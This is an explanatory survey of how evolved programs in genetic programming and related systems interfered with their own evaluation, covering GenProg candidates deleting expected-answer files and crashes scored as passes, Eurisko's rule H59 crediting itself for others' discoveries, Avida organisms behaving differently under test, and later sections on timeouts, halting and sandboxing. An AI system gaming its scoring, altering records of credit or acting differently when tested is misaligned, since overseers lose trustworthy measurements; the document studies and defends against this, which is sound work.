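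The output itself upset the measurement, as with the billion-digit number that crashes a sorting scorer, so the fix has to go into the simulator. It could check for overflow or reject any force that real equipment could not produce. The experience led Feldt to propose using evolution to find faults in software.

The tic-tac-toe player that exhausted its opponents' memory dates from the same year. Students in Risto Miikkulainen's graduate course at the University of Texas at Austin entered programs in a tournament of five-in-a-row, a form of tic-tac-toe, on an infinite board. Most entries searched ahead through possible moves, but one used neuroevolution, which evolves neural networks instead of programs. Its network took the board as input and output the coordinates of its next move.

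The network's output units used an exponential function, so it could choose from a very wide range of squares. With the ordinary exponential, for example, a value of 3 becomes a coordinate of about 20, and a value of 14 becomes about 1.2 million. Evolution favored a very distant first move because it won many games. The opponents enlarged their stored boards to include the new square, ran out of memory and crashed, which forfeited the match.

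The memory a distant move requires depends on how a player stores the board. A grid with a million squares on each side has a trillion squares, which at one byte each would take a terabyte of memory, far more than a student's computer had in 1997. A player that stored only the occupied squares would have needed a few bytes for the same move. The distant move was dangerous only because the opponents' programmers had assumed that play would stay in a small area.

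The opponents were part of the evaluation because match results determined the score. The tournament also counted an opponent's crash as a win. GenProg's harness had a related flaw. It recorded PHP's crashes as passes, but there the credit went to the program that crashed. A memory limit on the opponents would have made them crash sooner. The tournament could have rejected moves beyond a certain distance or voided any match in which a player crashed, though a losing player might then have avoided a loss by crashing.

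### Eurisko and the record of who discovered what

Douglas Lenat's Eurisko, though not a genetic programming system, also created new rules, kept the ones that seemed useful and had problems with its own scoring. Its rules were heuristics, or rules of thumb, for finding interesting ideas in fields such as mathematics, circuit design and war games. Each rule or concept had a number for its worth and a record of who or what had created it. The rules could modify other rules as well as concepts.

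In *EURISKO* (1983), Lenat reported that H59, one of the first rules his program Eurisko created, quickly reached a worth of 999, nearly the maximum. He and his colleagues could not see at first what it did so well. They then monitored it more closely and found that whenever the program made a conjecture of high worth, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers, so Eurisko credited it for work that other rules had done.

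Johnson (1984), in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own*, tells almost the same story. In this version, the rule searches the new concepts for those with the highest worth and enters its own name as their creator. Johnson interviewed Lenat and quotes his paper, so the article adds little independent evidence. This case is still better documented than many of the others, because Lenat's account is first-hand and names the rule.

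H59 worked entirely within Eurisko's memory and needed no access to files or other processes. The record of discoverers was also in that memory, where any rule could change it. If the scorer had kept its own log of which rule proposed each conjecture, H59 would have received no credit. By the working test, this was interference, unlike the Avida case.

Lenat found it "particularly difficult" to prevent this kind of behaviour. The rules had full access to Eurisko's code, so they could have changed any safeguard he added there. He finally put a small amount of code in a protected "meta-level" that the rest of the system could not modify. This separated the rules from the code that judged them, rather than separating Eurisko from the computer.

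Other faults had the same cause. When Lenat applied Eurisko to functions in Lisp, the language it was written in, the program discovered Lisp's basic data objects, called atoms. It could then damage its own running environment by overwriting part of the atoms' internal data. Lenat wrote that this was hard to prevent once the program had the ability. In another experiment, Eurisko created a rule that rated all machine-made rules as terrible and called for their elimination. That rule happened to be among the first eliminated, which ended the problem.

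Eurisko would still have won its best-known victory, in a 1981 tournament of the space-fleet game Traveller, even with a protected scorer. Under the game's rules, a hit reduced a ship's crew to the next lower power of ten, so a crew of 82 became 10. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them crews of 101. The first hit left 100, enough to run the ship at full strength. Lenat described such tricks as loopholes in the rules that had little to do with real naval design. The organisers responded by changing the rules for later years.

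### The two channels that have to stay open

If GenProg had used a language with no instructions for files, processes or networks, its candidates could not have deleted the expected answers, killed the shell or sent the email. But its web servers could not have been written in such a language, so ordinary software needs a sandbox around the running program instead. Lenat's protected code addressed a different risk, that a program might change its score when both were in the same enclosure. An enclosure can therefore protect both the host and the records if the candidate cannot reach the scores, the answers or the code that handles them.

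A confined program can still upset its evaluation through its inputs and outputs, which the harness needs in order to score it. Organisms in Avida could distinguish the test from the population by the test's fixed inputs alone. Feldt's controllers and the five-in-a-row player only needed to be allowed to output large numbers. A confined program also has to report that it has finished, and the harness might misread its exit status.

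## How common was interference, and was it selected for or accidental?

Nobody knows how often evolved programs interfere with their own evaluation. It happened in several systems built by different people, but most of the evidence is recollections of incidents, and the researchers who counted failed candidates did not count interference separately. More is known about the causes. Many of the known cases look like accidents, and a few produced false scores that selection could preserve. Avida is the only system with good evidence that a population adapted to a test over many generations.

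### What the anecdotes can support

Lehman and colleagues asked for stories on the field's mailing lists, received 90 submissions and published 32 anecdotes as a "greatest hits" collection. People without a story had no reason to write in, and the editors kept the stories they liked best, so the collection might look much the same whether interference spoiled one run in ten or one in ten thousand. Most of the 32 anecdotes are about surprises other than interference, such as simulated creatures that somersaulted when they were supposed to jump.

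There is also a bias in the other direction, because most incidents were never published. Lehman and colleagues give three reasons: many scientists consider surprise too subjective for a paper, the incidents were usually irrelevant to the question under study, and papers conventionally report the final successful experiments as if they were the only ones. A researcher who found that a candidate had deleted a file would typically fix the harness, rerun the experiment and publish the second run. Lehman and colleagues say that experienced researchers all know about such results, and suggest a survey to measure how often they occur.

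The anecdotes show that interference was not limited to one badly built harness, since GenProg, Feldt's aircraft simulator, the five-in-a-row tournament and Lenat's Eurisko came from separate groups working on different problems. But GenProg's seven incidents all come from one project, so they show seven ways a harness can fail and are little evidence of how many harnesses failed.

The rate of interference also has to be judged against the number of candidates tested, which was large for GenProg. For their assembly-code repairs, Schulte and colleagues made 100 runs on each of seven programs, with 40 candidates per generation and at most ten generations per run. Of the 700 runs, 462 found no repair. If all 462 ran to the limit, they tested about 185,000 candidates, so even a behaviour that occurs once in 100,000 candidates would probably have appeared.

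### What researchers did count

Some later studies counted rejected candidates. For *Program transformation landscapes for automated program modification using Gin* (2023), Petke, Alexander and colleagues made a million random patches to ten open-source Java programs. They applied no selection, so their figures show the effect of random editing alone. The table gives their results for single-edit patches, excluding duplicates.

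| | Edits to lines | Edits to statements |
|---|---|---|
| Patches tried | 73,301 | 61,066 |
| Compiled | 6,855 (9%) | 15,946 (26%) |
| Passed every test | 4,537 (6%) | 10,312 (17%) |

The compiler rejected most of the patches. About a third of those that compiled then failed a test. The two most common causes, almost equally frequent, were a wrong result and a crash when the program tried to use an object that did not exist. But the figures do not separate out interference, which would be counted as a failure if a patch deleted a file and then failed, or as a pass if it corrupted the comparison in its own favour.

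Eric Schulte's dissertation, *Neutral Networks of Real-World Programs and their Application to Automated Software Evolution*, has a similar limitation. Schulte tested 600 mutants of each of 22 programs and allowed each mutant roughly ten times the original's running time. On average 63% failed, but this figure combines compile errors, crashes, timeouts and wrong answers. The 2010 assembly paper describes "stack smashing" (overwriting the memory that controls where a program goes next) as common but gives no number.

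Qi and colleagues came closest to measuring a rate of false passes. They audited defects that GenProg and two related systems, RSRepair and AE, had reportedly repaired, and found that none of the patches gave correct output for 37 of 55 defects with GenProg, 14 of 24 with RSRepair and 27 of 54 with AE. The share of false passes among all candidates must have been far lower, because only candidates that passed the tests were reported. Many of the false passes came from weak tests and involved no interference.

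### Side effects that earned nothing

A candidate that kills its parent shell, hangs the build, sleeps forever or uses up the machine's memory normally gets no score and so has no offspring. Selection removes these candidates, but mutation keeps making new ones. If one mutant in 1,000 killed the shell, 100 full runs of GenProg (40,000 candidates) would contain about 40 such mutants, and they would be equally common in the first and last generations. Weimer does not report that any of these behaviours became more frequent during a run.

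The email is slightly different because sending it did not lower a candidate's score. A candidate could send email, pass its tests and have offspring that also sent email. The behavior could then spread by luck, or because the same program happened to contain a good repair, without contributing to any candidate's score.

Slow evaluation can also be a by-product of a trait that selection favours. In early genetic programming, candidate programs accumulated code that did nothing, which eventually made them so slow to run that the search nearly stalled. Lehman and colleagues explain that selection favoured this "bloat" because it protected the useful code. A random change to a bloated program is more likely to hit code that does nothing, so its offspring are more likely to keep their parent's score.

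### False scores that offspring can inherit

Feldt's overflowing controllers and the five-in-a-row player that made distant moves earned high scores through their own code, so their offspring could inherit the code and earn high scores too. Eurisko's H59 could persist without offspring because false credit raised its own worth and kept it in use.

Inherited false scores can spread quickly, even in the small tournaments of three used in the assembly experiments. If a share p of the population has a false score, the probability that none of the three candidates drawn has one is (1 − p)³, so the share in the next generation is 1 − (1 − p)³. This assumes that the same candidate can be drawn twice, offspring always inherit the false score, and no other candidate scores as high.

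Perfect copying is unrealistic here, because Schulte and colleagues produced 90% of new candidates by mutation and the rest by crossover. If only a fraction s of the offspring keep the false score, the share becomes s × (1 − (1 − p)³). The table starts with one false scorer among 40 candidates.

| Generation | All offspring keep it | 85% keep it | 30% keep it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
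| 1 | 7% | 6% | 2.2% |
| 2 | 20% | 15% | 1.9% |
| 3 | 50% | 33% | 1.7% |
| 4 | 87% | 59% | 1.5% |
| 5 | 99.8% | 79% | 1.3% |

While the false score is rare, each generation multiplies its share by about 3s, so it spreads only if more than a third of the offspring keep it. The values of 85% and 30% are rough guesses based on Schulte's measurements. About 30% of mutants pass a proper test suite, but 84.8% of bubble-sort mutants passed a minimal one that required only that they compile and run without crashing. A score that depends on something equally crude, such as always exiting at once, should survive most mutations. (Luck matters as well. Even with perfect copying, there is about a 5% chance that none of the first 40 tournaments draws the single false scorer.)

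For GenProg, the calculation applies only to false scores below the maximum, because a run ends when a candidate passes every test. A candidate that falsely passed only the bug test would still outscore the original program, so it could spread. The PHP crash counted as a pass on every test, so the first candidate to crash that way would have ended the run before it could pass on its code.

Selection may also have had little to do with finding the PHP patches. Qi and colleagues point out that most of GenProg's defects had only one failing test, so a nearly correct patch scored no better than a hopeless one. They argue that a genetic search "can easily devolve into random search" under those conditions. RSRepair, which searches at random, reportedly needed fewer trials than GenProg. GenProg probably found the PHP patches by chance rather than through gradual improvement, and a faulty harness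 accepted them.

### Why deleting the answers did not favour the deleter

The candidate that deleted the answer file did not gain a lasting advantage from the false scores that resulted. Lehman and colleagues report that every candidate tested after the deletion received a perfect score. Suppose the tenth of 40 candidates deletes the file. The first nine keep their correct scores, and the other 31 get full marks. If the search continues and nobody restores the file, all 40 candidates in the next generation get full marks. Because their scores are equal, tournaments then pick winners at random, and the deleter's descendants are as likely to become rarer as to become more common.

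Weimer's version suggests that a missing file instead matched only empty output. If so, selection would have favoured candidates that printed nothing, whether or not they could delete files.

The behaviour that selection favours also depends on the harness. If the harness restored the answer file before evaluating each candidate but still let candidates delete it, only the deleting program and its descendants would get the false score, so deletion would spread like any other inherited advantage.

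### Adapting to a test

Avida is the only known case here in which a population came to behave differently in a test and outside it. Copying speeds rose only after a delay, which suggests the behaviour took time to evolve or spread. It changed again after Ofria changed the test inputs. This is much better evidence of selection than a single strange program, because the behaviour changed with the test that determined which organisms survived. Nobody reports a comparable experiment with GenProg, such as correcting the harness halfway through a run and checking whether crashes became rarer.

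Lehman and colleagues describe a similar adaptation in neural networks that had to learn which objects were food and which were poison. Networks evolved that succeeded while ignoring the objects almost entirely. The experiment always alternated food and poison, so a network could simply reverse whatever had happened last time. The researchers fixed this by randomising the order. These networks had adapted to a pattern in the test without having to distinguish the test from anything else.

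### Why random changes find these behaviours

One reason is the number of attempts, and another is that the dangerous code is often already in the program, such as a cleanup routine that a single edit can redirect to the wrong file. In *The Evolution of Automated Software Repair*, Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) explain GenProg's successes by the "plastic surgery hypothesis", the idea that the code needed for a repair usually exists elsewhere in the same program. They add that most bugs are small and that GenProg's repairs usually changed one or two lines.

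Exploits can be just as simple. Qi and colleagues found that of the 110 GenProg patches that did give correct output on the tests, 104 were equivalent to a single deletion of functionality. In an early experiment, GenProg closed a security hole in the web server nullhttpd by removing its ability to handle POST requests, which browsers use to submit forms. None of the five ordinary tests used POST requests. According to Weimer, adding a sixth test led to a good repair.

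Software also tolerates random changes surprisingly well. For example, quicksort divides a list in two and sorts each part separately, so it can sort the parts in either order and get the same result. Researchers measure this tolerance, called mutational robustness, as the fraction of mutants that still pass all the tests. *Software Mutational Robustness* (2012) reports over 30% across 22 programs, and Schulte's dissertation gives an average of 36.8% and a minimum of 21.2%.

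These figures come from overlapping groups of researchers. Petke and colleagues, working separately, got rates of only 17% for statement edits and 6% for line edits, partly because many of their patches did not compile. About two-thirds of the patches that compiled passed the tests. The rate therefore depends on the language and the type of edit, but both groups found that a substantial minority of statement-level changes did no harm the tests could detect.

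This tolerance helps explain the incidents because a mutant has to keep running long enough to reach an instruction that sends an email or deletes a file. Tests also leave a lot unchecked. Of 35 bubble-sort mutants that Schulte examined after they had passed their tests, 12 printed different whitespace from the original. An unwanted side effect could escape the tests in the same way. Mutations that pass the tests can also accumulate. In another experiment, a sorting program still passed its tests after Schulte applied 250 successive mutations.

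### Does evolution "outwit" its designers?

Lehman and colleagues write of evolution "outsmarting" researchers and of fixes that "outwitted evolution's creative mischief", although they also say that evolution has no foresight or intentions. The metaphor is misleading for a candidate that kills its shell, since the candidate gains nothing and leaves no offspring. For the PHP crash, the metaphor mostly describes how the researchers felt when they found out. Weimer's comparison is with a child who gets into the bath as told but doesn't wash. It suits the empty-list repair better, because that program met the stated requirement and nothing more.

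Avida comes closest to justifying the phrase, since the population got past two versions of Ofria's test. Even there, the mutations occurred independently of the test.

Whether interference was selected for or accidental affects how to repair a harness. Restarting a run removes inherited interference until mutation produces it again, but it doesn't prevent accidental interference, which mutation produces at about the same rate in any population. If a population has adapted to a test, changing the test may favour a different way of passing it, as Ofria's random inputs did.

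## How did the field deal with programs that never stop?

A single mutation that keeps a counter from advancing can create an endless loop, so any search that breeds programs with loops will produce some that never stop. Researchers could foresee this problem, unlike the deleted answer files. Turing had proved in 1936 that no general procedure can decide whether a program will halt, and Calude and Stay start from this result in *Most Programs Stop Quickly or Never Halt*.

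Suppose a harness had a checker that correctly determined whether every program stops. Someone could then write a program that runs the checker on its own text, loops forever if the result is "stops", and stops if the result is "loops". Whichever result the checker gives for this program is wrong, so no such checker can exist.

A harness can detect that a program has stopped, but it can't always tell whether one that is still running will ever stop. A program still running after an hour may be in an endless loop or may need another minute. The harness can recognise some endless loops, because a program that takes no new input and returns to exactly the same state, including every memory cell, will repeat itself forever. But a loop that adds one to a 64-bit counter on each pass, at a billion passes a second, would take nearly 600 years to return to an earlier state. The harness still has to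 score that program, so it must end the run at some point.

### Languages that always stop, and caps on loops

The simplest remedy is to leave loops out of the language. A formula tree such as (x × y) − (x + 2) finishes after one visit to each of its parts. Langdon (2007), in *Mapping Non-conventional Extensions of Genetic Programming*, observes that conventional GP research excludes memory and iteration. This makes evaluation safe, but a program without loops or recursion can't sort a list of arbitrary length.

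Programs that never stop were a problem before genetic programming. In *A Learning Machine* (1958), Friedberg described a procedure that tried many programs on a stored-program computer and chose, for each location in the program, the instruction most often associated with a successful result. A trial that never ends gives no result to count and blocks the trials after it, so a learning machine of this kind needs a rule for when to count an unfinished trial as a failure.

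Cramer (1985), in *A representation for the adaptive Generation of simple sequential programs*, evolved programs that multiply numbers in languages with bounded loops. A bounded loop has a number of repetitions fixed before it starts, so it always ends. This restriction means the languages are not fully Turing equivalent, so some computations can't be written in them.

A program that is certain to stop may still take far too long. Suppose x starts at 1 and an outer loop runs 40 times. On each pass, an inner loop adds 1 to x as many times as the value x had when the inner loop began. Each pass therefore doubles x, and the program performs about a trillion additions. Cramer imposed a timeout as well, but according to the computer scientist David Goldberg, he still calculated a fitness for programs that had timed out.

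Koza's 1992 book allowed loops that repeat an action until some condition holds, and capped the number of iterations. A cap on each loop still allows very long runs, because loops can contain other loops. With a cap of 100, three nested loops can run the innermost action a million times. A cap on the total number of iterations across the whole program prevents this.

Push, a language that Lee Spector and others designed for evolving programs, takes the second approach. *The Push3 Execution Stack and the Evolution of Control* (Spector, Klein and Keijzer, 2005) describes an interpreter that keeps everything still to be executed in a single stack and repeatedly removes and executes the top item. In the previous version, some loops ran inside the interpreter's own code, where a step counter had less control over them. Push3 turns each loop into a series of items on the stack, so the interpreter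 can count them and stop between any two. Spector and colleagues set limits of 150 to 1,000 steps.

They also limited the size of programs, typically to between 100 and 250 items, and an instruction that would exceed the limit did nothing. A step limit isn't enough by itself when programs can build new code as they run. An instruction that doubled a list could turn one item into a trillion in 40 steps, well within their smallest step limit.

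### Comparing programs while they are still running

If the harness accepts answers only from programs that have finished, all these limits discard whatever answer an interrupted program had reached. Astro Teller, in *Genetic Programming, Indexed memory, the Halting problem, and other curiosities* (1994), discussed an "anytime" method, which takes the answer from the program's memory instead. Indexed memory is a set of numbered cells that a program can read and write. If the harness treats the contents of a chosen cell as the program's current answer, it can stop the program at any moment and score that answer, whether or not the program would ever have halted.

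Maxwell (1994), in *Experiments with a coroutine execution model for genetic programming*, extended this idea from single programs to the whole population. A coroutine is a routine that can pause partway through and later resume from the same place. Maxwell's harness treated every candidate as one:

1. The harness runs each candidate in the population for N steps and pauses it. N is adjustable and can be as low as one.
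2. It scores each candidate on what it has done so far.
3. It breeds new candidates from those with the better scores, and the newcomers take the places of others in the population.
4. It runs the newcomers by themselves until they have executed as many steps as everyone else.
5. It resumes the whole population for another N steps and repeats the cycle.

When candidates run in short turns, one in an endless loop uses no more steps than the others. If the loop achieves nothing, the candidate's score falls behind and selection removes it, so the system doesn't need to determine whether it would have halted. Tierra also ran its organisms in short turns but did not compare them by score.

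In a 2000 email, Maxwell explained that his early experiments advanced every candidate in each cycle. He later saved time by advancing only the candidates he was about to compare, making sure they had all executed the same number of steps.

Maxwell tested the coroutine model on the Santa Fe trail, a standard problem in which a simulated ant follows a broken trail of food across a grid and scores by how much it eats. The population held 1,000 programs, with 100 new ones in each cycle. Maxwell limited each ant to 600 ticks of simulated time so that the results could be compared with Koza's. Maxwell reported that the coroutine model found more efficient programs than the usual method, which evaluates a whole generation before breeding the next, and that it needed less effort than Koza's method.

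The coroutine model saves work partly by not running every newcomer to the limit. Suppose N is one and the run ends at tick 600. Advancing the established population of 1,000 takes 600,000 ticks. With 100 newcomers arriving at each tick, catching up takes 100 × (1 + 2 + … + 600), or about 18 million. Running the same 61,000 candidates for 600 ticks each would take about 37 million, so the coroutine model roughly halves the work. Most of the remaining work is catching up, which takes more ticks as the run goes on.

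Faster ants also have an advantage in this model, because they have eaten more at any given tick. The greater efficiency of Maxwell's programs may therefore come more from constant selection for speed than from the handling of endless loops, but a single task can't separate the two effects.

As Maxwell pointed out, the model works only if a half-finished run has a meaningful score. An ant that has eaten 30 pieces of food by tick 300 has made measurable progress. But a program that computes for 299 steps and prints its answer on the 300th looks the same as a useless one until it prints. GenProg's tests have the same problem, because a web server either returns the right page or doesn't.

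Early scores can also be misleading. In a tournament at tick 100, an ant that has eaten 20 pieces but will circle forever from then on would beat one that has eaten only 10 but would reach 80 by tick 600. The better ant may then leave the population before its advantage appears.

Maxwell assigned each instruction a simulated duration in ticks, which for some instructions was zero. A loop made only of zero-tick instructions would never use up its ticks, so the harness would never interrupt it. The usual version of the ant task avoids this because every pass through a program ends in a move or a turn, each of which takes one tick. In a richer language, the harness would have to count some time for every pass through a loop.

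### How long is worth waiting?

Maxwell's method removes the need to choose a time limit for each candidate, but most harnesses require one. The harness rejects sound programs if the limit is too short and spends most of its time on endless loops if it is too long. Two lines of theory are relevant to this choice.

Langdon and Poli (2006), in *The Halting Probability in von Neumann Architectures*, studied random programs on T7, a simple simulated computer with seven instructions: an addition, an unconditional jump, a conditional jump and four ways of copying data. T7 has no stop instruction, so a program halts by running past its end. Langdon and Poli found that the fraction of programs that halt falls towards zero roughly as 1/√N, where N is the program length. Poli and Langdon (2006), in *Efficient Markov chain model of machine code program execution and halting*, then built a probability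 model of execution that closely fits the simulations and handles programs of millions of instructions. In their model, halting programs execute about √N instructions on average.

A rough argument gives both results. Suppose every jump lands at a random place in the program. After k instructions, the chance that the next jump lands on code that has already run is about k/N. These chances add up, as in the birthday problem, so after about √N instructions the program has probably returned to old code, where it usually stays in a loop. To halt, the program has to run off its end before that happens. Each jump has roughly a 1/N chance of landing close enough to the end, and the program makes about √N jumps before it starts looping, so the overall chance of halting is about √N × 1/N, or 1/√N.

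The table shows the scale of the effect if the constants in both formulas are one.

| Program length | Fraction that halt | Average instructions executed by those that halt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 10 |
| 10,000 | 1% | 100 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |

These figures support a short limit. Of 1,000 random programs, each 10,000 instructions long, about ten halt, after executing 100 instructions on average. A limit of 1,000 instructions would cut off at most one of those ten, because no more than a tenth of a group can reach ten times the group's average. The other 990 programs never finish, so they run to the limit and use 990,000 instructions, compared with about 1,000 for the ten that halt. Doubling the limit would therefore nearly double the computation.

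Adding a stop instruction makes halting easier but does not make the programs more useful. Langdon compared T7 with T8, which has an explicit stop, and found that the search space still scaled poorly. One reason is that if one instruction in eight is a stop, a random program tends to end after about eight instructions, before it has done much.

Evolved programs differ from random ones, however, because selection favours parents that finish, and their offspring inherit most of their code. GenProg started from software that already worked. The T7 results therefore apply much better to the first generation of a search that starts from random machine code than to its twentieth generation or to a repair like GenProg's.

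Calude and Stay asked how likely a program still running at time T is ever to stop. They proved that for any chosen level of error, one can compute a T after which this probability falls below that level, but the proof assumes a probability distribution over running times. With the example distribution in their paper, the waiting time for an error below one in a thousand is about ten steps plus a constant that depends on the machine, whatever the program's length. The wait is so short because the distribution makes each running time at most about half as likely as the one a step shorter. To set a real time limit for a harness, a researcher would need to measure the distribution for the programs the search breeds.

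Another of their results, which needs no such assumption, is that the times at which a program of N bits could stop become increasingly sparse beyond a certain threshold. The threshold is more than 2^(2N) steps, which for a 100-bit program is over 10^60. A computer running a billion steps a second since the Big Bang would have completed fewer than 10^27. Even beyond the threshold, a particular program could still stop at one of the sparse times.

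A toy machine in the same paper shows how a time limit can reject programs that would have halted. It has eight three-bit programs, two of which never halt. The other six stop at times 1, 1, 8, 14, 15 and 16. A limit of 5 would reject four of these six, and the limit must be at least 16 to keep them all. The right limit is easy to find here because every program's running time is known. For larger machines, no procedure can list the running times for every program length.

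The threshold also depends on the machine. Calude and Stay point out that a sufficiently powerful instruction can finish a long computation in one step, and an inefficient simulator can make a short one last almost indefinitely. Hamkins and Miasnikov's proof in *The halting problem is decidable on a set of asymptotic probability one* (2005) also works only for particular kinds of machine. It shows that a fast procedure can decide halting for almost all programs, with the share of exceptions approaching zero as programs grow.

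The theory supports giving up early in general but doesn't give a time limit for a particular harness. A more useful way to set one is to time a known good program and allow some multiple of that, as Schulte did when he gave each mutant about ten times as long as the original. A search that starts from random programs has no original to time, but it can start with a short limit and lengthen it if good candidates keep running out of time.

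### Instructions, processor time and elapsed time

The unit of the limit matters as well as its size. A harness can limit the number of instructions a candidate executes, the processor time it uses, or the wall-clock time it takes.

| What the limit counts | What it can miss | Does a rerun give the same result? |
|---|---|---|
| Executed instructions | A single instruction that takes very long or waits for something outside the program | Yes, if the candidate's inputs and random numbers are the same |
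| Processor time | Sleeping and waiting, and often work done by child processes | Nearly, on the same machine |
| Elapsed time | No delay, but it can blame a candidate for a busy machine | Not reliably near the limit |

An instruction count gives the same result on a laptop and a supercomputer, which makes experiments repeatable. It suits languages like Push, whose interpreter handles every step anyway. Its weakness is that instructions require different amounts of computation. Multiplying two numbers with a billion digits each may count as one step, just like adding one to three.

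In *Leveraging Evaluation Time to Produce Simple Machine Learning Models with Genetic Programming*, Sambo (2022) found that formulas containing sines and cosines took longer to evaluate than formulas of the same size made from simpler operations. Sambo used evaluation time to measure a candidate's complexity. In one version, many candidates ran in parallel and joined the population as soon as they finished, so quick ones could breed earlier and selection partly favoured speed. On regression tasks, this produced more accurate and simpler formulas than standard genetic programming.

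Processor time reflects how long slow instructions take and is largely unaffected by other programs on the machine. It doesn't advance while a candidate waits, so limiting it didn't stop GenProg's sleeping programs. Unix also normally applies a processor-time limit to each process separately, so a candidate that starts ten child processes can use about ten times its limit unless the harness adds up their time.

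Elapsed time is the only one of the three that directly limits how long the harness waits. A limit on it catches programs that sleep, wait on a slow network or loop forever, and it needs no special interpreter. The 2010 assembly work used a simple eight-second limit of this general kind. But elapsed time also depends on what else the computer is doing. Sambo found that measured evaluation times varied between runs and that changing the processor's management settings reduced the variation.

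Small variations in running time can change which candidates survive. Suppose a sound candidate finishes each test within the time limit nine times in ten, and has to pass six tests. If the delays are independent, it passes all six only 53% of the time. A search that tests it once and stores the result will discard it almost half the time, and may keep an equally slow rival that ran when the machine was less busy.

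A harness can use an instruction count to decide the score and a much longer elapsed-time limit to catch anything the count misses. If a candidate reaches the longer limit, the harness can run it again on an idle machine before recording a failure. Counting instructions in most ordinary software requires extra tools, so repair systems rely mainly on time limits.

### What score should a timed-out candidate get?

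Stopping a candidate leaves the question of how to score it, and the rule can determine what evolves. Suppose the task is to sort ten lists, with one point for each correct list and a limit of 1,000 steps per list. The population contains three candidates:

- *Slow* sorts correctly but inefficiently. It finishes the six short lists and runs out of time on the four long ones, leaving them out of order.
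- *Idle* stops at once and returns each list unchanged. One of the ten happens to be in order already.
- *Restless* sorts every list correctly within the limit and then checks its work forever.

| Rule for a timeout | Slow | Idle | Restless | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any timeout makes the whole score zero | 0 | 1 | 0 | Idle |
| Partial credit for the lists it finished | 6 | 1 | 0 | Slow |
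| The list as it stands when time runs out | 6 | 1 | 10 | Restless |

Given the same behaviour, each rule selects a different program. The first rule favours a program that does nothing and stops over one that sorts but never stops. This is especially harmful early in a search, when few candidates stop. If only ten in 1,000 stop, the other 990 score zero, and a nearly correct program among them has no advantage over a hopeless one.

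Partial credit lets *Slow* survive and improve but discards *Restless*, which needs only one change to become a perfect solution. The third rule keeps *Restless* and gives it full marks, even though nobody could use it without setting their own time limit. If the author wanted a program that finishes, that rule is a misspecified fitness function.

Spector and colleagues found a real version of *Restless*. They wanted programs that could tell whether a list of true and false values contained an even number of trues, and in some runs they imposed no penalty for reaching the step limit. One evolved program placed eight values on a stack and then repeated a single instruction endlessly. The instruction removes two values and puts back "true" if they match and "false" if they don't, so after seven comparisons only the correct answer is left. The loop continues, but a Push instruction does nothing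 when the stack holds too few values, so the answer stays in place until the interpreter stops the program.

The program returned the right answer for lists of even length and the opposite answer for lists of odd length. The tests couldn't reveal this error because every list had eight values. Spector and colleagues then varied the lengths by adding as many as four false values to each list, and they added a mild penalty for programs that didn't stop. Their next runs produced a program that stopped by itself and worked for lists of any length. Since they made both changes at once, the result doesn't show how much the penalty contributed.

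A mild penalty has an advantage in the sorting example. If *Restless* lost one point for timing out, it would still score nine and have offspring, and any offspring that stopped after sorting would score ten. In other runs, Spector and colleagues used a penalty so severe that no program exceeding the limit could reproduce. That penalty would have removed *Restless* along with the programs that looped uselessly.

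When the harness scores a program's last output, the exact moment it stops the program matters. A candidate that switches endlessly between "true" and "false" is right or wrong depending on whether the harness stops it after an odd or even number of steps. With an instruction limit, it at least gets the same score each time. With an elapsed-time limit, its score is nearly random, and a search that records only one result can count a lucky stop as a correct answer.

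Recording a timeout separately from the program's output lets researchers change the penalty for timeouts without changing how the interpreter stops programs. *Clojush*, a version of the Push system written in Clojure, returns the final contents of the stacks with a label, "normal" or "abnormal". "Abnormal" usually means that the program reached its limit.

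## How did the field keep crashing and destructive code away from the host machine?

A time limit stops a program that runs too long, but a program can crash the harness or delete a file within its first millisecond. Some researchers guarded against this by limiting what a candidate program could express, while others let candidates do almost anything and tried to contain the damage.

### Formulas that cannot fail

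Koza's 1992 book required closure, meaning that every function must accept any value that another function or an input could give it. Crossover can put any branch anywhere in a tree, so a function that fails on some values will eventually receive them. Division fails when the divisor is zero, and the logarithm has no real value for zero or negative numbers. Koza therefore used protected versions of both. His protected division returns 1 when the divisor is zero, while many other systems return 0.

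Protected operators change the rules of arithmetic, and selection can favour formulas that depend on the change. If division by zero returns 0, for example, x ÷ x is 0 when x is 0 and 1 otherwise, so evolved formulas can use it as a test for zero that the researcher never supplied. A formula that relies on this test fails at x = 0 when copied into a language with ordinary division.

Protection can also hide a fault. If the tests use x = 1, 2, 3 and 4 and a formula contains 1 ÷ (x − 3), protected division returns a harmless 0 at x = 3, but the result at x = 3.001 is 1,000. Ordinary division would have failed on the third test. Neither formula interferes with the harness, so a sandbox would make no difference.

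Protected division also takes more computation. Langdon (2025), in *Improving a Parallel C++ Intel AVX-512 SIMD Linear Genetic Programming Interpreter*, used processor instructions that add 64 one-byte numbers at once. There is no such instruction for integer division, and instructions that treat all the numbers alike can't easily make an exception for a zero divisor. Langdon therefore replaced division with a table of all 65,536 possible answers. The processor can look up only 16 answers at a time, so 64 divisions take four lookups, while 64 additions take one instruction.

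Closure doesn't prevent very large numbers. A few nested exponentials exceed what a computer can store. The harness then has to handle the result sensibly, and Feldt's aircraft simulator failed to do so.

### Interpreters with their own instruction sets

An interpreter can run programs with memory, and even loops, without giving them access to the host. GPengine, a system by Peter Nordin that Langdon used, is a small example. Each instruction names one of four arithmetic operations, one of eight registers (storage cells) for the result, and two inputs. One input is a register and the other is a register or a constant. With constants from 0 to 127, there are about 35,000 possible instructions, and each can only change one of the eight registers. Tierra's simulated computer protected the host from self-copying programs in the same way. In both systems, the protection depends on the interpreter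 checking every address or register number.

Push skips any instruction that lacks inputs, as did an earlier stack-based system by Tim Perkis. Orlov and Sipper objected in *Genetic Programming in the Wild* (2009) that this enlarges the search space with code that does nothing. Skipping instructions also doesn't carry over to ordinary languages, which reject such programs.

The main drawback of an interpreter used to be that it was slow, because it has to look up each instruction before carrying it out. Nordin (1994), in *A Compiling Genetic Programming System that Directly Manipulates the Machine Code*, reported that evolving native code improved performance by "a magnitude of three" over a conventional system in an interpreted language. The phrase probably means about a thousandfold rather than threefold, since the conventional system was itself being interpreted.

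The gap can now be much smaller. Langdon's interpreter looks up each instruction once and applies it to 64 test cases together. Its fastest version ran four programs of four instructions on 64 cases each, a total of 1,024 operations, in 1,111 processor instructions, or about 1.1 per operation. This efficiency depends on having many test cases and very simple operations.

### Machine code with and without restrictions

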